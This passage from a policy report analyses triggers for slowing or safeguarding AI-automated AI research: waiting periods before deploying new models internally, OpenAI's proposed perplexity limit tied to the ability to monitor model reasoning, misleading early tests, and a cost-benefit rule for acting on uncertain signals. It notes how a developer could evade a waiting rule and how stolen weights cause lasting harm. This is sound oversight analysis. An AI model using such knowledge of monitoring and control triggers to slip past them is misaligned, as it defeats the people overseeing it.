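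The wait slows research less than its length suggests, because researchers keep using the previous model. Suppose research runs at 2.5x the baseline speed with the old model and would run at 3x with the new one. In a two-month wait, the developer would lose one month of baseline progress, which is ten days of research at 3x. If the old model gave 2x and the new one 4x, the developer would lose four months of baseline progress, or one month of research at 4x. The wait therefore slows research most when the new model is much better than the last, which is also when waiting is most useful.

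Two groups have estimated the effect over several generations of models. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, projected that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and a 14-day wait by about two weeks. The estimate for the longer wait rests on the generous assumption that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, a later milestone, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Both estimates come from the takeoff model of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group for which Lifland writes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent models would be.

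Häggström calculates that the 14-day waits would add up to 84 days, assuming six more generations of models and no progress during the waits. He considers even that far too little. He argues that a company that may be on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay this, whatever its competitors do. Amodei considers stopping infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He writes, however, that Anthropic would stop if it believed that AI could not be built safely.

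A 14-day delay does very little to slow AI down, though Lifland calls the effect non-negligible and expects it to be larger than that of Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining. In his group's model, the pretraining delay slows AI by only two or three days because other research continues. The 14 days are more useful as time for testing. A developer could run Davidson's ten tasks within two weeks, while its researchers are still using the older model.

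The rule also leaves room for evasion. Tech Trenches points out that alignment, security and safety work are exempt and that the company itself decides what counts as safety work. The distinction is hard to draw because some work, such as a tool that finds bugs in training code, serves both safety and capabilities. A developer could also produce a series of small improvements, none of which clearly advances the frontier. Logs of what each model worked on would let an outside evaluator check for both kinds of evasion.

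### A limit on perplexity

OpenAI has proposed a measure that is available even earlier, while a model is still in pretraining. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it has not seen before. If the model gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N.

Lower values mean better predictions. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published approximate values for several of the company's models, measured on its internal code, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 22, 2026). The third column converts each value into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model assigned to the correct token, assuming the values use natural logarithms.

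| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What appeared at about this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on a limit and not go past it until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. They would define "well enough" by a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, made this company policy in outline. In it, OpenAI favors perplexity alongside other evaluations and says the conditions for passing the first threshold should focus on how well people can monitor a model. PYMNTS's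 *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* noted that Pachocki had not set a first limit or a date.

A perplexity limit is useful to a developer worried about accelerating research because it does not depend on how much staff use the model, and nobody has to work out whether AI caused the progress. Pachocki attributes the steep improvement in OpenAI's perplexity values in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation. A trigger that counts only AI-attributable progress might miss such gains, although the resulting models would be just as capable as if AI had driven the progress. Pachocki also thinks AI could produce an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. A perplexity limit would detect those advances in the first model trained with them, before anyone had used it.

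The largest weakness is that pretraining is only part of how models improve. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that perplexity barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress over that time came from training after pretraining and the shift to reasoning models. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's value in 2023 would not have been crossed for most of that period, even as the models became far more useful for research.

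OpenAI acknowledges this weakness, and also that nobody knows the lowest perplexity a model could reach. Text is partly unpredictable, so perplexity has a floor above zero. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38% of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.60, but only 13% if it is 0.30. It is difficult to choose a limit when the same step could be a large advance or a modest one.

Comparing companies is harder still, because developers use different test data and split text into tokens differently. Microsoft's AI chief objected that their scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS. This is a serious problem for an industry-wide limit, but a much smaller one for a developer that wants a trigger for its own models and keeps the same test data.

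### Evidence that early signals can be wrong

Tests tend to use tasks whose answers a computer can check, but research often has no such answers. A test that gives credit for working code and finished experiments could therefore pass a model whose conclusions experts would reject.

Long time horizons may be misleading for the same reason. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts based on METR's measurements with data on how AI is used inside OpenAI and Google. Real work there was messier, and the tasks AI could complete were much shorter than the forecasts implied. From June to October, the length of tasks that models could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate also grew far more slowly than METR's trend would predict. Part of the gap might arise because staff give better models harder and vaguer work, but a halt based on METR's trend could still come well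 before models can do months of real research.

### When to act on an early signal

Whether a developer should act on a signal that may be wrong depends mostly on what the action costs. The following rule is this report's own. Act on an early signal if

p·h·L > p·c·L + (1 − p)·c·F.

Here p is the chance that the signal is right and h is the expected monthly harm without the safeguard if it is right. The safeguard costs c a month. L is the number of months by which the signal beats the later trigger, and F is how long a false alarm lasts before the developer can drop the safeguard. The left side is the harm avoided by acting early, and the right side is what the safeguard costs if the signal is right plus what it costs if the signal is wrong. Dividing by p·L gives

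h > c × (1 + (1 − p)·F / (p·L)).

With p = 0.3, L = 9 and F = 12, h must exceed about 4.1c. A signal that is probably wrong can therefore justify a safeguard, if the harm the safeguard prevents each month is more than about 4.1 times its monthly cost. The threshold is 13c at p = 0.1 and about 2.3c at p = 0.5.

Suppose that h is 10 units a month, in any currency, and that each safeguard would prevent all of the harm:

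| Safeguard | Monthly cost | Harm needed to justify it | Worth starting early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed records of AI research work | 0.2 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Real-time monitoring | 2 | 8.2 | Yes |
| A halt to development | 15 | 62 | No |

No safeguard prevents all harm, which changes the result for the more expensive ones. If monitoring prevented half of the harm, h would have to exceed 16.4 to justify it, so it would no longer be worth starting early. Records would still be worthwhile even if they prevented only a tenth of the harm. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan take a similar position on government policy, recommending action now on measures that would have minimal downside if the risks of automated research turned out to be overblown.

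The rule undervalues protection against permanent harm if h covers only what happens in the months before the later trigger. A thief who copies the weights in month 3 can still use them years later, so h should include all the later harm from that theft. This can justify acting on an early signal to strengthen security, even though security costs far more than record-keeping. The same reasoning could justify a halt if the signal pointed to a catastrophe rather than ordinary damage.

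The drawbacks and benefits of a waiting period last equally long, so F equals L and the rule becomes h > c/p. At p = 0.3, a 14-day wait is worthwhile if a month of unprotected use would do more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a month of waiting. The harm from waiting may be quite small, since researchers can keep using the old model.

### Combining early tests with observed acceleration

Davidson would pause development after either of his warning signs unless strong protections were in place. The rule above suggests a milder response to a passed test than to a measured doubling, because the test is more likely to be wrong. A developer could start keeping detailed records and tighten security when a model passed the test, and save the most burdensome safeguards for a measured doubling or much stronger evidence from further tests.

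Observed acceleration would then be a backstop for the speed-ups that tests miss. If a test caught 70% of accelerations like the one in the gradual example, safeguards that relied on the test alone would never start in the other 30% of cases. With a 12-month average as a backstop, they would start in month 5 when the test worked and in month 17 when it did not, or after 8.6 months on average. Anthropic's experience in 2026 supports keeping the backstop, because most of its acceleration came from assistance that a test of independent research might have missed.

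Measuring the pace can also make early action less burdensome, because a developer can learn sooner that an alarm was false. If it takes six months to tell a doubling from chance, and the developer could drop the safeguard then instead of after 12 months, the harm needed to justify the safeguard would fall from 4.1c to 2.6c. A flat trend is convincing evidence of a false alarm only if researchers have been using the model heavily, because the trend would also be flat if they hardly used it.

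This does not work if the early response is a halt, because the pace of a stopped research program can't show what the model could do. Davidson's small trial would help. If a two-month trial with a few employees could settle the question, F would be two months, and a halt would be justified if the harm exceeded 1.5 times the halt's cost. In the table's example, the harm would have to exceed 23 units a month, which is still more than the 10 units at stake but far less than the 62 required if a false alarm lasted a year.
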